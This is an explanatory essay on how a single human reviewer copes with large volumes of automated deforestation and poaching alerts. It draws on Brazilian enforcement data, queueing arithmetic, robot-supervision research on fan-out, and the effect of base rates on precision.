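# Human Oversight When One Person Reviews Automated Alerts Across a Vast Territory

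## How automated alerts reach a single reviewer

Environmental agencies and park authorities monitor large territories with satellites, cameras and microphones. Software searches the images and audio for signs of forest clearing or poaching and sends out alerts. An alert is an automated message that an event, such as tree loss or a person on a trail, has probably occurred at a given place and time. An alert alone does not confirm the event, so a reviewer has to decide whether to dismiss it, check it further or pass it on for action. The reviewer is often a single analyst, or a single operator in a park's control room.

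Automated alerts are easier to produce than reviewers are to add. Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, argues that large-scale remote enforcement is imperative given the volume of alerts and the limited staff and money of environmental agencies. Its technical note reached the Senate in January 2026 with the Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026). The effect of such a load on the quality of human judgement is less obvious than it seems.

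### The sensors and the detectors

Most satellite detectors look for a sharp drop in greenness from one image to the next (Global Forest Watch, *Early Warning Systems for Deforestation*, 2018). GLAD (Global Land Analysis and Discovery), from the University of Maryland, uses optical images. *Uptake of Deforestation Alerts with WRI tools* (Carter, 2025) lists two versions. One uses the Landsat satellites, with 30-metre pixels and a new image every eight days. The other uses Sentinel-2, with 10-metre pixels and a new image every five days, and covers only the Amazon basin. Cloud blocks the view of both, sometimes for months. RADD (Radar for Detecting Deforestation) uses the Sentinel-1 satellites' radar, which passes through cloud. It covers humid tropical forest in the Americas, Africa and Southeast Asia, and maps clearings as small as a tenth of a hectare.

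Brazil's national space research institute, INPE, started DETER in 2004 to give quick warnings of new clearing. INPE also produces PRODES, the annual record of clear-cutting, which specialists map from satellite images. DETER is less automatic than GLAD or RADD because INPE's interpreters trace clearings on screen, but Ibama receives the same kind of message, that something has probably happened at a particular place. Accounts of DETER's pace differ. Global Forest Watch gave five days at most in 2018, while the environmental news site Mongabay wrote in May 2026 that INPE processes the imagery every 15 days.

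Satellites can record little evidence of poaching, so parks put sensors on the ground. A camera trap is a weatherproof camera that takes a picture when something warm moves in front of it. Older models store their pictures on a card until someone walks out to collect it. Because battery power and bandwidth are scarce, some newer models use a small image classifier to sort pictures on the device (person, vehicle, animal, nothing) and transmit only those of interest. Acoustic detectors are microphones, often placed high in a tree, with software that detects the sound of a gunshot or a chainsaw. They cover every direction, while a camera covers a few metres of one trail, but a gunshot alert can only arrive after the shot.

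### From a clearing to a fine

When a crew fells thirty hectares of forest in Pará, in the Brazilian Amazon, the next usable image shows bare ground in place of canopy, and DETER's outline of the clearing goes to Ibama. Ibama's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* (2026) describes how the agency overlays DETER alerts on maps of protected areas, Indigenous lands, settlements, public forests and the rural land registry, then ranks them with a system called Crotalus.

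The reviewer has to find out more than whether trees fell, because a landowner may hold a permit. By Ibama's own count, permits covered 500 of the 5,120 km² cleared in the Brazilian Amazon in 2025, or about a tenth of the area. So the reviewer looks for a clearing permit in a federal database, compares images from several dates to fix the outline, and searches the land registry for a name. (Landowners fill in that registry themselves, which makes the name a lead and not proof of ownership.)

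The case can then go to a field team or lead to a remote embargo, a ban on using the land that is imposed without a site visit. Of the 1,217 inspection orders Ibama issued in 2025, 1,122 were for field operations and 95 for remote ones. But one inspection order can cover many properties, and about half of the agency's Amazon embargoes are remote, as Jair Schmitt, Ibama's director of environmental protection, told Mongabay for *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026).

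Inspecting sites in person is slow. The Japan Times (2023) described a mission near the town of Uruará, in Pará, while Ibama's helicopters were out for maintenance. Twelve agents, only two of whom had any field experience, drove more than 200 kilometres on rough dirt roads and visited five cleared sites in 12 hours. At one site, the loggers seemed to have left minutes earlier.

If the inspectors find an offence, they write an infraction notice with a fine and can embargo the land. The case can still fail after that, even if the reviewer judged the alert correctly. Ibama wrote 14,644 infraction notices in 2025, 6,467 of them for harm to vegetation. That year it issued 8,379 first-instance rulings on new and old cases, against a target of 10,000, and it links the shortfall to a lack of staff. Offenders can then appeal, and Wallace Lopes of ASCEMA, the association of federal environmental agents,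 told Mongabay that they usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines.

### From a trail camera to a court

A poaching alert follows a similar process, but much faster. Suppose a man with a rifle walks past a camera near a park boundary at dusk. The camera takes a picture, the classifier labels it "person", and within minutes it appears on a screen in the control room. The operator has no permit database to consult and must judge whether the man is a poacher, a ranger on patrol or a villager with every right to use the path. If he looks like a poacher, the operator has to work out whether any patrol can get to him before he reaches the animals, or at least before he leaves the park. A gunshot detector gives the operator even less information, only a few seconds of sound and an approximate position.

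Legal action also differs between forest and poaching alerts. An agency can sanction cleared land from a desk months later, but there may be no case against a poacher unless the patrol catches him or the picture is good enough to identify him. If the patrol does catch him, prosecutors will want the weapon, any carcass, the rangers' statements and a time-stamped photograph that a defence lawyer cannot discredit. Opening an alert a day late therefore matters little for forest clearing, but in most cases it leaves the reviewer of a poaching alert with only a record of where poachers walk.

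### Measuring the detector and measuring the oversight

The base rate is the share of monitored cases in which the target event occurs. Sensitivity is the share of those events that the detector flags. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real event.

An invented example keeps them apart. An agency monitors 10,000 forest plots for a week, and trees fall in 50 of them. The detector flags 100 plots: 40 with real clearing and 60 where nothing happened. The base rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Sensitivity is 40 in 50, or 80%. Precision is 40 in 100, or 40%. The reviewer feels the precision all day, since six alerts in ten lead nowhere. The sensitivity is invisible from the desk. Ten clearings never produced an alert, and nothing on the screen gives them away. (Precision also ignores the law: a clearing with a valid permit counts as a correct alert.)

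Oversight quality depends on the people as well as the software, so a better detector does not guarantee better oversight. It means how many serious events get the right action in time and how many wrong actions the reviewer prevents. Both counts are necessary, because a reviewer who sent every alert on for action would do well on serious events, at least until the field teams ran out of hours, but would prevent no wrong actions. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would prevent wrong actions but miss the serious events.

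### Three jobs under one name

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It considers oversight effective only when it tangibly improves outcomes, and warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better decisions. It says people can exercise judgement during design, during live operation or in later audits. For forest and poaching alerts, these are separate jobs, often done by different people.

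One of the reviewer's jobs is to judge individual alerts, such as whether an outline shows an illegal clearing or whether a man is a poacher. The EDPS concentrates on this live stage because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

Someone also sets the rules for alerts: the smallest clearing to report, which municipalities get priority, the weights in a ranking system such as Crotalus, and how confident a classifier must be before the camera transmits a picture. Whoever sets these rules affects more alerts than any reviewer does, but may never open one.

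Auditing the system means sampling both dismissed alerts and places that produced no alert, then finding out what was really there. Brazil is unusually well equipped for this because INPE maps each year's clearing for PRODES whether or not DETER, the faster system, raised an alert. Anyone who compares the two maps can find clearings that DETER missed.

People who call for "human oversight" tend not to say whether they mean judging single alerts, setting the rules for handling them, or auditing error rates. On 4 November 2026 a Brazilian Senate committee approved a bill on AI, sensors and drones in environmental protection that requires human supervision of decisions with legal effects, as the Senado Federal reported in *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). That phrase alone could describe any of the three. The difference matters most when there are many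 alerts. Ten times as many alerts need ten times as many single judgements, if each is to get the same care. Changing a rule takes about the same effort for a hundred alerts as for a million, and an auditor who wants to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points needs roughly the same sample in either case. A surge in alerts therefore strains the judging first. But a reviewer who judges every alert correctly still provides poor oversight if the list is badly ranked, and taking more care over each alert will not reveal the ranking problem.

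### How many people, for how much land

Published counts of Brazil's inspectors differ, and they do not all cover the same people. In April 2026, Mongabay gave a figure of 750 for Ibama's inspectors across all of Brazil's biomes, not just the Amazon. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil has lost over half of its environmental inspectors* (2025) reports 771 federal environmental inspectors in June 2025, a count obtained through an access-to-information request. Another Brasil de Fato article gives 771 as the number of Ibama field agents, so 750 and 771 almost certainly describe the same workforce at slightly different dates. Mongabay's *Environmental agents intensify strike amid record fires in Brazil* (2024) gives ASCEMA's count as 700.

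The figure of 1,250 does not fit with the others. Mongabay used it in May 2026 for the agents who patrol the Brazilian Amazon, an area it likened to Western Europe, but did not name the agencies they work for. The figure may include staff of ICMBio, the federal agency for protected areas, though that is a guess, so it is not a reliable count of Ibama's inspectors. Ibama had 3,174 employees in 2025, including office staff.

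On the better-documented figures, each inspector answers for about 11,000 km² of Brazil, an area the size of Jamaica. This somewhat overstates the burden because state agencies and police forces also enforce environmental law, but it also leaves out inspectors' other work, since more than half of Ibama's infraction notices in 2025 had nothing to do with vegetation. Brasil de Fato counts about 1,800 inspectors in 2009 and 630 in 2021, and the number has recovered only slightly since then. Ibama appointed 460 new officials in September 2025, including 330 environmental analysts, some of whom may become inspectors.

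Appleton, Courtiol and colleagues (2022) give the standard estimate of ranger numbers in parks and reserves in *Protected area personnel and ranger numbers are insufficient to deliver global expectations*. They gathered staffing data from 176 countries and territories between 2017 and 2021, modelled the missing figures, and estimated that there are no more than 286,000 rangers worldwide, or one for every 72 km² of protected land. The average is one per 31 km² in Asia, 76 km² in Africa, 226 km² in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 244 km² in Oceania. They used the shortfall in protected-area budgets to estimate that effective management needs one ranger per 26 km². A congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature had recommended one per 5 km² in 2016.

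The figure of 72 km² per ranger understates the area that each ranger available to answer an alert must cover. As Appleton and colleagues stress, the term "ranger" covers visitor management, community relations and ecological monitoring as well as law enforcement, and many rangers are off duty at any given hour.

All these figures are for people who inspect, patrol or look after land, not people who read alerts. Ibama's inspectors do some of both, but a shortage of patrols is a different problem from a shortage of time to read alerts, and hiring for one need not relieve the other.

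### The argument to be tested

The worry about oversight under load can be set out as a chain of premises.

1. Better detection multiplies alerts. This would be false if filtering and grouping improved as fast as the sensors, so that no more messages reached the reviewer.
2. Reviewing time is fixed. This would be false if agencies hired reviewers, or moved people to the desk, at the pace at which alerts grew.
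3. So the time per alert falls, or the share of alerts reviewed does. This would be false if reviewers had enough idle time to absorb the extra load.
4. Hurried or missing judgements are worse. This would be false if a glance settled most alerts as well as a long look, or if the alerts nobody read were the ones that mattered least.
5. Therefore oversight quality falls. This could be false even with everything above it true, if the extra alerts exposed more serious events than the poorer judgement lost, or if field teams could not have acted on better judgements anyway.

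A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day and receives 96 alerts has five minutes for each. With 960 alerts, the same reviewer can give each one thirty seconds, or give five minutes to one in ten and leave the rest unread.

More alerts do not necessarily reduce the number of sound judgements a reviewer makes about serious events. Suppose the reviewer still spends five minutes on each alert and picks 96 of the 960 at random, and the new alerts are as precise as the old ones and concern equally serious events. The reviewer then makes about as many sound judgements about serious events as before, although the share of flagged events that get an answer falls by nine tenths. The number of sound judgements would fall only if the reviewer hurried, the new alerts were worse than the old ones, or the load changed how the reviewer treated each alert. It would rise only if someone chose the 96 alerts better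 than chance would.

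## What happens when alerts exceed review capacity

A reviewer with too many alerts can hurry, leave some unread, or let them wait. Letting a poaching alert wait is often as bad as not reading it, even if it eventually gets its full two or five minutes of review. The delay becomes serious well before the reviewer runs out of hours.

Review capacity is the number of alerts the available reviewers can judge properly in a given time. An operator who clicks through 500 pictures an hour but misses a man with a rifle has a review capacity below 500 an hour. Response capacity is the number of confirmed alerts that field teams or officials can act on in a given time. A park with ten operators and one patrol vehicle has ample review capacity but very little response capacity.

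### A queue in the control room

Suppose a park's cameras trigger 10,000 times a day, mostly because of animals and moving grass, and five of those triggers show real intrusions. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, so on average it flags 4.75 of the five. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,995 triggers, which adds about 200 false alarms. The operator therefore receives about 205 alerts a day. She can review 30 an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour shift, so she seems to have more than an hour to spare.

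But alerts arrive unevenly. Several come at once and the later ones wait, while the quiet minutes before them are already lost. The simplest formula for the resulting delay is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where λ is the average number of alerts that arrive in an hour, μ is the average number the operator can judge in an hour, and W is the mean time in hours from an alert's arrival to her decision. With 205 alerts in eight hours, λ is 25.6 and W is 1/(30 − 25.6), or about 14 minutes. Judging the alert takes two of those minutes. The rest is waiting.

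If triggers rise by 15%, to 11,500, perhaps because the grass has grown after rain, the operator receives 235 alerts. That is still fewer than 240, but the mean time to a decision is now about 90 minutes.

| Triggers a day | Alerts a day | Share of shift spent judging | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,200 | 169 | 70% | 7 minutes | 1% |
| 10,000 | 205 | 85% | 14 minutes | 11% |
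| 11,500 | 235 | 98% | 90 minutes | 72% |
| 12,500 | 255 | over 100% | no stable value | nearly all, eventually |

The last column matters most to a patrol. If rangers can catch an intruder only when the operator decides within half an hour, the 15% rise in triggers increases the share of intrusions lost to delay from about one in nine to almost three in four. This happens even though the classifier is as good as before and the operator judges each picture with the same care.

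About 11,770 triggers produce 240 alerts a day, and at that load the formula no longer gives a finite answer. With 12,500 triggers, the operator falls behind by 15 alerts a day. After 30 shifts she has about 440 unread alerts, nearly two full days of work, and the backlog keeps growing as long as the load stays at that level.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and judging times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the alerts in order of arrival, drops none, and works at the same pace however long the queue gets, and that the queue has run long enough to settle.

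These assumptions don't quite hold in a park. If every picture took exactly two minutes to review, the waiting would halve and the averages would fall to about 8 and 46 minutes. Bursts lengthen the waits, because alerts arrive in clumps rather than at random, as when a herd of goats walks past six cameras. When the reviewer is busy 98% of the time, a queue that starts empty takes weeks of shifts to build up to its 90-minute average, so a manager who tries the heavier load for a few days would see much shorter waits.

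Working hours are a bigger problem than any of these. In the example, all 205 alerts arrive during the shift. If they arrived evenly around the clock, 136 would be waiting when the operator started in the morning, and she would need more than six hours to catch up. Anyone who passed a camera at eleven at night would be long gone by the time she saw the alert. A park in that position would gain more from moving the shift to the hours when poachers are active than from a faster operator.

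### How busy is too busy

Utilisation is the share of working time that tasks occupy. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) summarises several earlier findings on it. In air traffic simulations from 1978, the average delay to a task rose steeply as controllers' utilisation increased from 65% to 75%. In a 2007 experiment on redirecting cruise missiles, operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation, and the same threshold appeared in later work on drones.

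If 70% also holds for camera alerts, the park's operator can properly judge 168 alerts a day rather than 240, and she was already over capacity before the grass grew. That assumption is doubtful, because sorting pictures is simpler than routing aircraft and each picture is a separate case, whereas routing one aircraft badly makes the next decision harder.

In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, 28 paid participants from a university's student community set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. The fitted error rate rose in a straight line, from about 28% when participants had been busy a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy nine tenths of the time, with no sudden jump at 70%. Participants worked without pause between breaks, so their utilisation rose with the time since their last rest, and either could explain the increase in errors. Lee and colleagues found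 no build-up of errors from one spell of work to the next, but the trials lasted 20 minutes at most, so this is weak evidence about the seventh hour of a shift.

The evidence for leaving slack in a reviewer's workload is decent, but the evidence for any particular number is much weaker. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo reached a similar view from a simulation in which several operators shared a set of robots and seemed to do better when they worked below their maximum.

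### What robot supervision adds

Robotics researchers have worked on a version of this problem for two decades. They call the number of robots one person can run at once "fan-out." Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) calculates it by dividing how long a robot makes useful progress after a command (activity time) by how long the person needs to deal with the robot (interaction time). A related measure, neglect time, is how long the robot can run while the person ignores it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the similar idea of neglect tolerance to work out how much of a supervisor's time a robot's autonomy frees for other robots.

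Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the version with neglect time:

FO = NT/IT + 1

A robot that runs alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention has a fan-out of 18/2 + 1, or 10. While it runs, the operator can serve nine other robots.

The same calculation works for cameras. If the park's 205 alerts come from 100 cameras, each camera needs no attention for about 232 minutes of the shift between alerts and then takes two minutes of the operator's time, so her fan-out is 117 cameras. But with 117 cameras she would be judging alerts every minute of the shift, and at that load the queue grows without limit. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and it is a mistake to staff a control room to reach it. Cameras can also build up a longer queue than robots. A stuck robot sends no more requests while it waits,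 so the queue can never be longer than the number of robots, but a camera keeps sending pictures.

Alerts can still overlap or wait for review when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots by remote control, uses timings from single robots to estimate that ten of them would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper adds that such averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

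This research improves on the queue formula mainly in its account of interaction time, which Olsen and Wood split into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two don't depend on how hard the problem is, and they should grow with the number of robots. In one test with simulated robots in a maze, slowing the robots down let people run about 4.4 at once instead of 1.6, and the effort per robot rose by roughly 40%. Olsen and Wood calculated that effort from their own equation because they could not time people's thinking, so the support is indirect. On a smaller screen that forced people to scroll, the effort rose by 25% to 46%.

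Even a small increase of this kind would greatly delay the park operator's decisions. If more cameras or a clumsier screen added 15 seconds to each alert while the load stayed at 205 a day, she could judge 26.7 alerts an hour instead of 30, and the mean time to a decision would rise from 14 minutes to 55.

How many robots people could manage in the mazes also depended on the robots' abilities. People could keep about 1.5 going at once if the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 5.1 if the robots planned a way around it, and 9.1 if the mazes also had fewer obstacles. The effort per robot hardly changed, so the gain came from robots needing help less often. For a camera network, the equivalent is a classifier that sends fewer needless alerts.

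Cummings and Mitchell measured a delay that the queue formula leaves out. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones and timed how long a drone that needed attention waited. The wait averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong. Adding these waits to the fan-out equation cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

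Those percentages do not transfer directly to a control room, because only three people tested each version of the software, and a reviewer with an alert list has much less to spot unaided. But an operator who is guiding one patrol by radio when the next picture arrives is in much the same position as the drone operators, and this probably happens on a normal evening in a small park.

### Ibama's desk and Ibama's trucks

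Review capacity is the number of hours available multiplied by the number of cases a person can settle in an hour. The hours may well be fixed, at least for a year or two, but an agency can still change its capacity by changing that rate.

Ibama has used satellite images to embargo land in the Amazon without sending agents there. Jair Schmitt told Mongabay that an agent who travels to clearings issues about two embargoes a day, at a cost of roughly 50 reais a hectare. Working remotely, the same agent can issue up to ten a day at 3.54 reais a hectare. Landowners and their allies in Congress dispute the legality of remote embargoes.

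The comparison somewhat overstates the desk's advantage, because it sets an average of two a day in the field against a maximum of ten at the desk, and Schmitt made it while defending remote embargoes against a bill to ban them. But the field figure is hard to reconcile with the mission near Uruará, where 12 agents visited five sites in a day, less than half a site per agent. If two a day is the output of a team, the desk's advantage is much larger than fivefold.

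Ibama issued 51% more embargoes in the Amazon in 2023–2025 than in 2020–2022, and 81% more violation notices for harm to vegetation, according to the Brazilian government (2025). The number of inspectors grew far less. But a new government that wanted more enforcement took office at the start of 2023, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better tools and how much from political will.

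Remote embargoes may also make up a smaller share of the embargoed area than of the number of embargoes. *Combate ao desmatamento ilegal*, a slide presentation by Ibama's then president, Rodrigo Agostinho, lists 3,824 patches of land that Ibama embargoed remotely from August 2024 to July 2025, totaling 57,800 hectares, or about 15 hectares each. All of the agency's Amazon embargoes that year covered 519,400 hectares. If that total includes the remote ones, they made up about a ninth of the area, even though Schmitt puts them at around half of all embargoes.

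Faster desk review also creates work for other people. Someone has to check that the owner of embargoed land has stopped using it, and Agostinho lists separate field operations for that purpose, one of which seized 52 farm machines and 72 tonnes of soy. Each infraction notice also needs a ruling, and Ibama was already behind on those. So review capacity for forest clearing isn't fixed, at least over a few years, but part of the load moves to the people who inspect embargoed land and rule on notices.

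### Fewer alerts, and more of them answered

Brazil's alert counts also count against the premise that alerts keep multiplying. The best national series comes from MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-mapping project that merges the alerts of several detection systems and publishes them after checking each one against high-resolution images. MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) gives these figures:

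| Year | Published alerts | Area cleared (hectares) | Share of area with an authorisation or enforcement action, as of that year's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 56,275 | 1,220,095 | 5% |
| 2020 | 98,636 | 1,639,444 | 10% |
| 2021 | 90,271 | 1,873,709 | 28% |
| 2022 | 80,076 | 2,115,078 | 36% |
| 2023 | 83,733 | 1,839,012 | 42% |
| 2024 | 60,902 | 1,240,933 | 54% |
| 2025 | 46,170 | 984,794 | 65% |

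Published alerts have fallen by more than half since 2020 because people cleared less land. MapBiomas removes false alarms and merges duplicates before publishing, so the count doesn't measure a reviewer's actual workload, but it gives a sense of scale. Desk review of every confirmed clearing in Brazil would take dozens of staff rather than thousands. At ten cases a day, reviewing all 46,170 alerts from 2025 once would take about 4,600 working days, or 21 people for a year. At two a day, it would take 105 people. Ten a day is optimistic, but the total covers every biome and includes many cases that belong to state agencies.

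The 65% in the last column of the table is the share of all clearing from 2019 to 2025 that the authorities dealt with, not just clearing in 2025, as a MapBiomas researcher confirmed for Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation declines as Brazil reduces forest loss nationwide* (2026). The authorities have had six years to issue fines for clearing from 2019. MapBiomas also adjusted the values for 2019 and 2020 to fit its current method.

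The share also includes lawful clearing. Of the area cleared in those seven years, 29.2% overlapped an authorisation and 42.0% overlapped an embargo, a fine or another enforcement action, with some land in both groups. The mix varies widely between states. In Tocantins, 68.6% of the cleared area had an authorisation and 14.7% an enforcement action, compared with 1.3% and 56.4% in Pará. The combined share is higher in Tocantins, at 74% against 57%, mainly because so much of its clearing was legal. Authorised clearing is growing in the Amazon too, according to ICV's *Unauthorized deforestation continues to be the norm in the Brazilian Amazon*.

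A more useful figure from the same data excludes land with an authorisation. Enforcement had reached about half of the remaining area, 3.9 of 7.7 million hectares. MapBiomas counts actions by state and federal agencies, so the result is not Ibama's alone. Because the figure measures area, agencies can raise it by targeting the largest clearings while thousands of small alerts go unanswered. An overlap on the map between an enforcement action and an alert also does not show whether the action came in time to stop any clearing.

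### When patrols are the limit

In Peru, more reviewers could not have fixed the biggest obstacles to using deforestation alerts. Global Forest Watch's *Triumphs and Challenges of Using Deforestation Alerts in Peru* (2019) looked at how park managers, prosecutors, Indigenous communities and others used the GLAD alerts, three years after their release there. Users complained about technical problems, such as cloud and false alarms in dry forest, but they had more trouble responding to the alerts. Many, including law enforcement agencies, had no money or staff to reach the remote places where the alerts showed clearing. Some did not know which agency was supposed to respond, and others believed the responsible officials were corrupt. These conditions may have changed since 2019.

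Rangers respond to an alert after the operator reviews it, so the slower of the two steps limits how many intrusions get a response. Suppose the park in the example has enough rangers to answer two calls a day. The classifier flags nearly five real intrusions a day, and a quick, accurate operator confirms nearly all of them, but the rangers can still reach only two. A second operator would shorten the wait for review, which may help the rangers arrive in time, but would not let them answer a third call.

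Review still matters when patrols are scarce. Without an operator, the rangers would have to pick two of 205 alerts each day. Only about one alert in 43 is real, so they would meet an intruder roughly once in three weeks. When the operator screens the alerts first, almost every patrol goes to a real intrusion. Her dismissals become more valuable as patrols become fewer, because each wasted trip uses up a larger share of the rangers' capacity. Confirming more intrusions than the rangers can answer becomes less useful.

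### Whether to review everything

An agency with enough people for every alert would seem to have solved the problem. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, argue that it might have made things worse. They model a security team that defends a computer network. Three layers of software together flag 98.4% of attacks, and also 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share p of the alerts, picked at random. They correctly pass on 90% of the real attacks they see and wrongly pass on 5% of the false alarms. The chance that an attack leads to action is then

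D = 0.984 × [0.90p + (1 − p)]

and the chance that a harmless event does is

F = 0.143 × [0.05p + (1 − p)]

When analysts review all of the alerts instead of 12%, F drops from 0.126 to 0.007, but D also drops, from 0.971 to 0.885.

The term (1 − p) produces this result because the software in this model acts by itself on every alert that no analyst reads. Human review can therefore only cancel actions. It cancels 95% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones, so people miss more attacks as they review more alerts. The result follows from the model's assumptions, and the simulation adds nothing beyond the two equations.

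Whether the trade is a bad one depends on the costs. The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. Among 10,000 events, going from 12% review to full review would let through about 17 more attacks and prevent about 1,170 wrong actions, or 68 for each extra attack. A bank might refuse that bargain and a hospital that cannot afford to have its systems shut down by mistake might take it. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere in between, but their equations do not support this. Both are straight lines in p, so for any fixed price on a missed attack and a wrong action, the best choice is to review either everything or nothing. A point in between wins only with something extra, such as a cap on wrong actions or analysts who tire as the load grows. Aljumaily and colleagues leave fatigue out and list it among the model's limits. (Models of AI oversight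 do include it.)

For forests and parks, the assumption about unread alerts should be reversed, because patrols do not respond to images nobody has opened and Ibama does not embargo land without an official's decision. If unread alerts lead to nothing, the term (1 − p) disappears and the chance of action on a real event is 0.984 × 0.90p. This chance is 0.106 at 12% review and 0.885 at full review. The full-review figure is the same as before, but it is now the best result available rather than the worst. More review increases the chance of action until the field teams reach the limit of what they can respond to.

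A manager cannot tell whether to add reviewers without knowing what the system does with unread alerts. If the system acts on them, reviewers protect people from wrong actions but also block some correct ones. If it does nothing, every unread alert about a real event is a miss, so a long queue does the same harm as a detector that fails to detect those events.

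## False alarms and irrelevant alerts

Of the 205 alerts that reach the park operator each day in the worked example, about 200 show animals or moving grass. People usually call such alerts "false positives", but they use the term for several different things. In Global Forest Watch's *How accurate is accurate enough?*, a false positive is a 30-metre pixel that the map marks as forest loss or gain although nothing changed there. An inspector who drives all day to a clearing and learns that the owner had a permit may also call that a false positive, even though the satellite correctly detected the clearing.

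A false alarm is an alert for an event that did not happen. An irrelevant alert is for an event that happened but calls for no action because it was natural or lawful. An alert for a real, unlawful event that nobody could reach in time, or at all, fits neither definition.

| What happened | In a forest | On a park trail | What reduces these alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Haze or a flooded swamp resembles a clearing | The classifier labels moving grass "person" | A more accurate detector |
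| A natural event | A storm or landslide brings trees down | Does not arise, since people and gunshots have no natural cause | Knowledge of causes |
| A lawful human act | A farmer clears land under a permit | A ranger walks past | Permit records, patrol schedules |
| An unlawful act out of reach | The crew left months ago, or no road leads there | The poacher has left the park | Faster alerts, more patrols |

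A more accurate detector removes only the false alarms. Suppose that rangers and villagers cause 40 of the park's 9,995 harmless triggers a day. The classifier should label these "person", and with a sensitivity of 95% it does so for 38 of them. The operator now gets about 242 alerts a day, slightly more than the 240 she can review. With a perfect classifier she would get 45, all showing people but only five showing intruders. Her workload would fall by four fifths, but eight in nine alerts would still be irrelevant. At that point, a list of the day's patrol routes would help her more than a better camera.

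### Real events that need no action

Wind alone can clear a large area of forest. *New 2017 "Hurricane Winds" in Peruvian Amazon*, from the forest-monitoring project MAAP, describes seven such blowdowns, which MAAP's analysts first found through GLAD alerts. Each covered between 24 and 900 hectares and had a fan shape that pointed along the storm's path. Some were inside protected areas. The alerts were accurate, since the trees had fallen, and a 900-hectare gap in a protected area would probably rank near the top of any list sorted by size and location. A reviewer who knows the fan shape can dismiss such an alert quickly, and software that sorts alerts by cause might do it for her.

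Fire can change the mix of alerts from one year to the next. In *Evaluation of operational satellite-based disturbance detection products in Brazilian primary forests*, Potapov, Turubanova and colleagues (2026) estimated how much humid primary forest each cause damaged in Brazil. Clearing for farms and mines accounted for about 480,000 hectares in 2023 and 419,000 in 2024, while the total damaged area rose from 1.6 to 6.0 million hectares, mostly because of fire. Deforestation would therefore have made up 30% of the area flagged in 2023 and only 7% in 2024, even for a detector that flagged every disturbance without error.

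Those shares exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many detectors miss light surface fires, and excluding low-severity damage, the shares are 44% and 20%. Some fires are also crimes, so an agency that investigates arson would want those alerts. But the share still fell between the two years, while the area of deforestation hardly changed.

Newer alert systems cover more kinds of change. *Rapid monitoring of global land change* (2025) presents DIST-ALERT, which uses Landsat and Sentinel-2 images to flag vegetation loss worldwide, including loss from farming, logging, fire and drought, "but without attribution". Natural variation in climate accounted for the largest share of the change it recorded in 2023, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD researchers create first system to track near real time changes*. Global Forest Watch now combines DIST-ALERT with RADD and both versions of GLAD,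 as Berger, Carter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Turn to GFW's Integrated Disturbance Alerts*. The combined layer's name has changed from "integrated deforestation alerts" to "integrated disturbance alerts". The new name is more accurate, but someone looking only for illegal clearing has more alerts to sort through.

Satellite images also don't show whether clearing was authorised. Most of the cleared area in Tocantins had an authorisation, and almost none in Pará did. The same detector, making the same few errors, would therefore send a reviewer in Tocantins mostly irrelevant alerts about authorised clearing, and a reviewer in Pará hardly any such alerts. *GLAD Deforestation Alerts, Explained* (Weisse and Pickens, 2020) notes that GLAD also detects harvests on tree plantations.

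Faster sensors help with late alerts. According to Weisse and Pickens, GLAD's delay ranges from three days to several months, depending on cloud cover. In and around Berbak National Park in Indonesia, fires burned the forest in September and October 2019, but most of the GLAD alerts came between March and May 2020. Radar avoids much of that delay, but a park may still lack the vehicles or roads to reach the clearing. Even when an alert comes too late for a patrol, it may still be useful for imposing an embargo remotely.

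### The arithmetic of rare events

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags. Among N cases there are bN real events, of which the detector flags sbN. There are (1 − b)N harmless cases, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. Precision is the share of all those alerts that are real, and N cancels out:

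P = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

For the park's cameras, as first described, b is 5 in 10,000, s is 95% and f is 2%. Precision is therefore 2.3%, or one real alert in 43. (The false-alarm rate is also close to 2%, but only by coincidence.)

If intrusions became ten times as common, precision would rise to 19% with no change in the software. The next table keeps sensitivity at 95% and varies the other two quantities.

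| Real intrusions per 10,000 triggers | Precision if f is 2% | Precision if f is 0.2% | Precision if f is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 19% | 70% |
| 50 | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| 500 | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |

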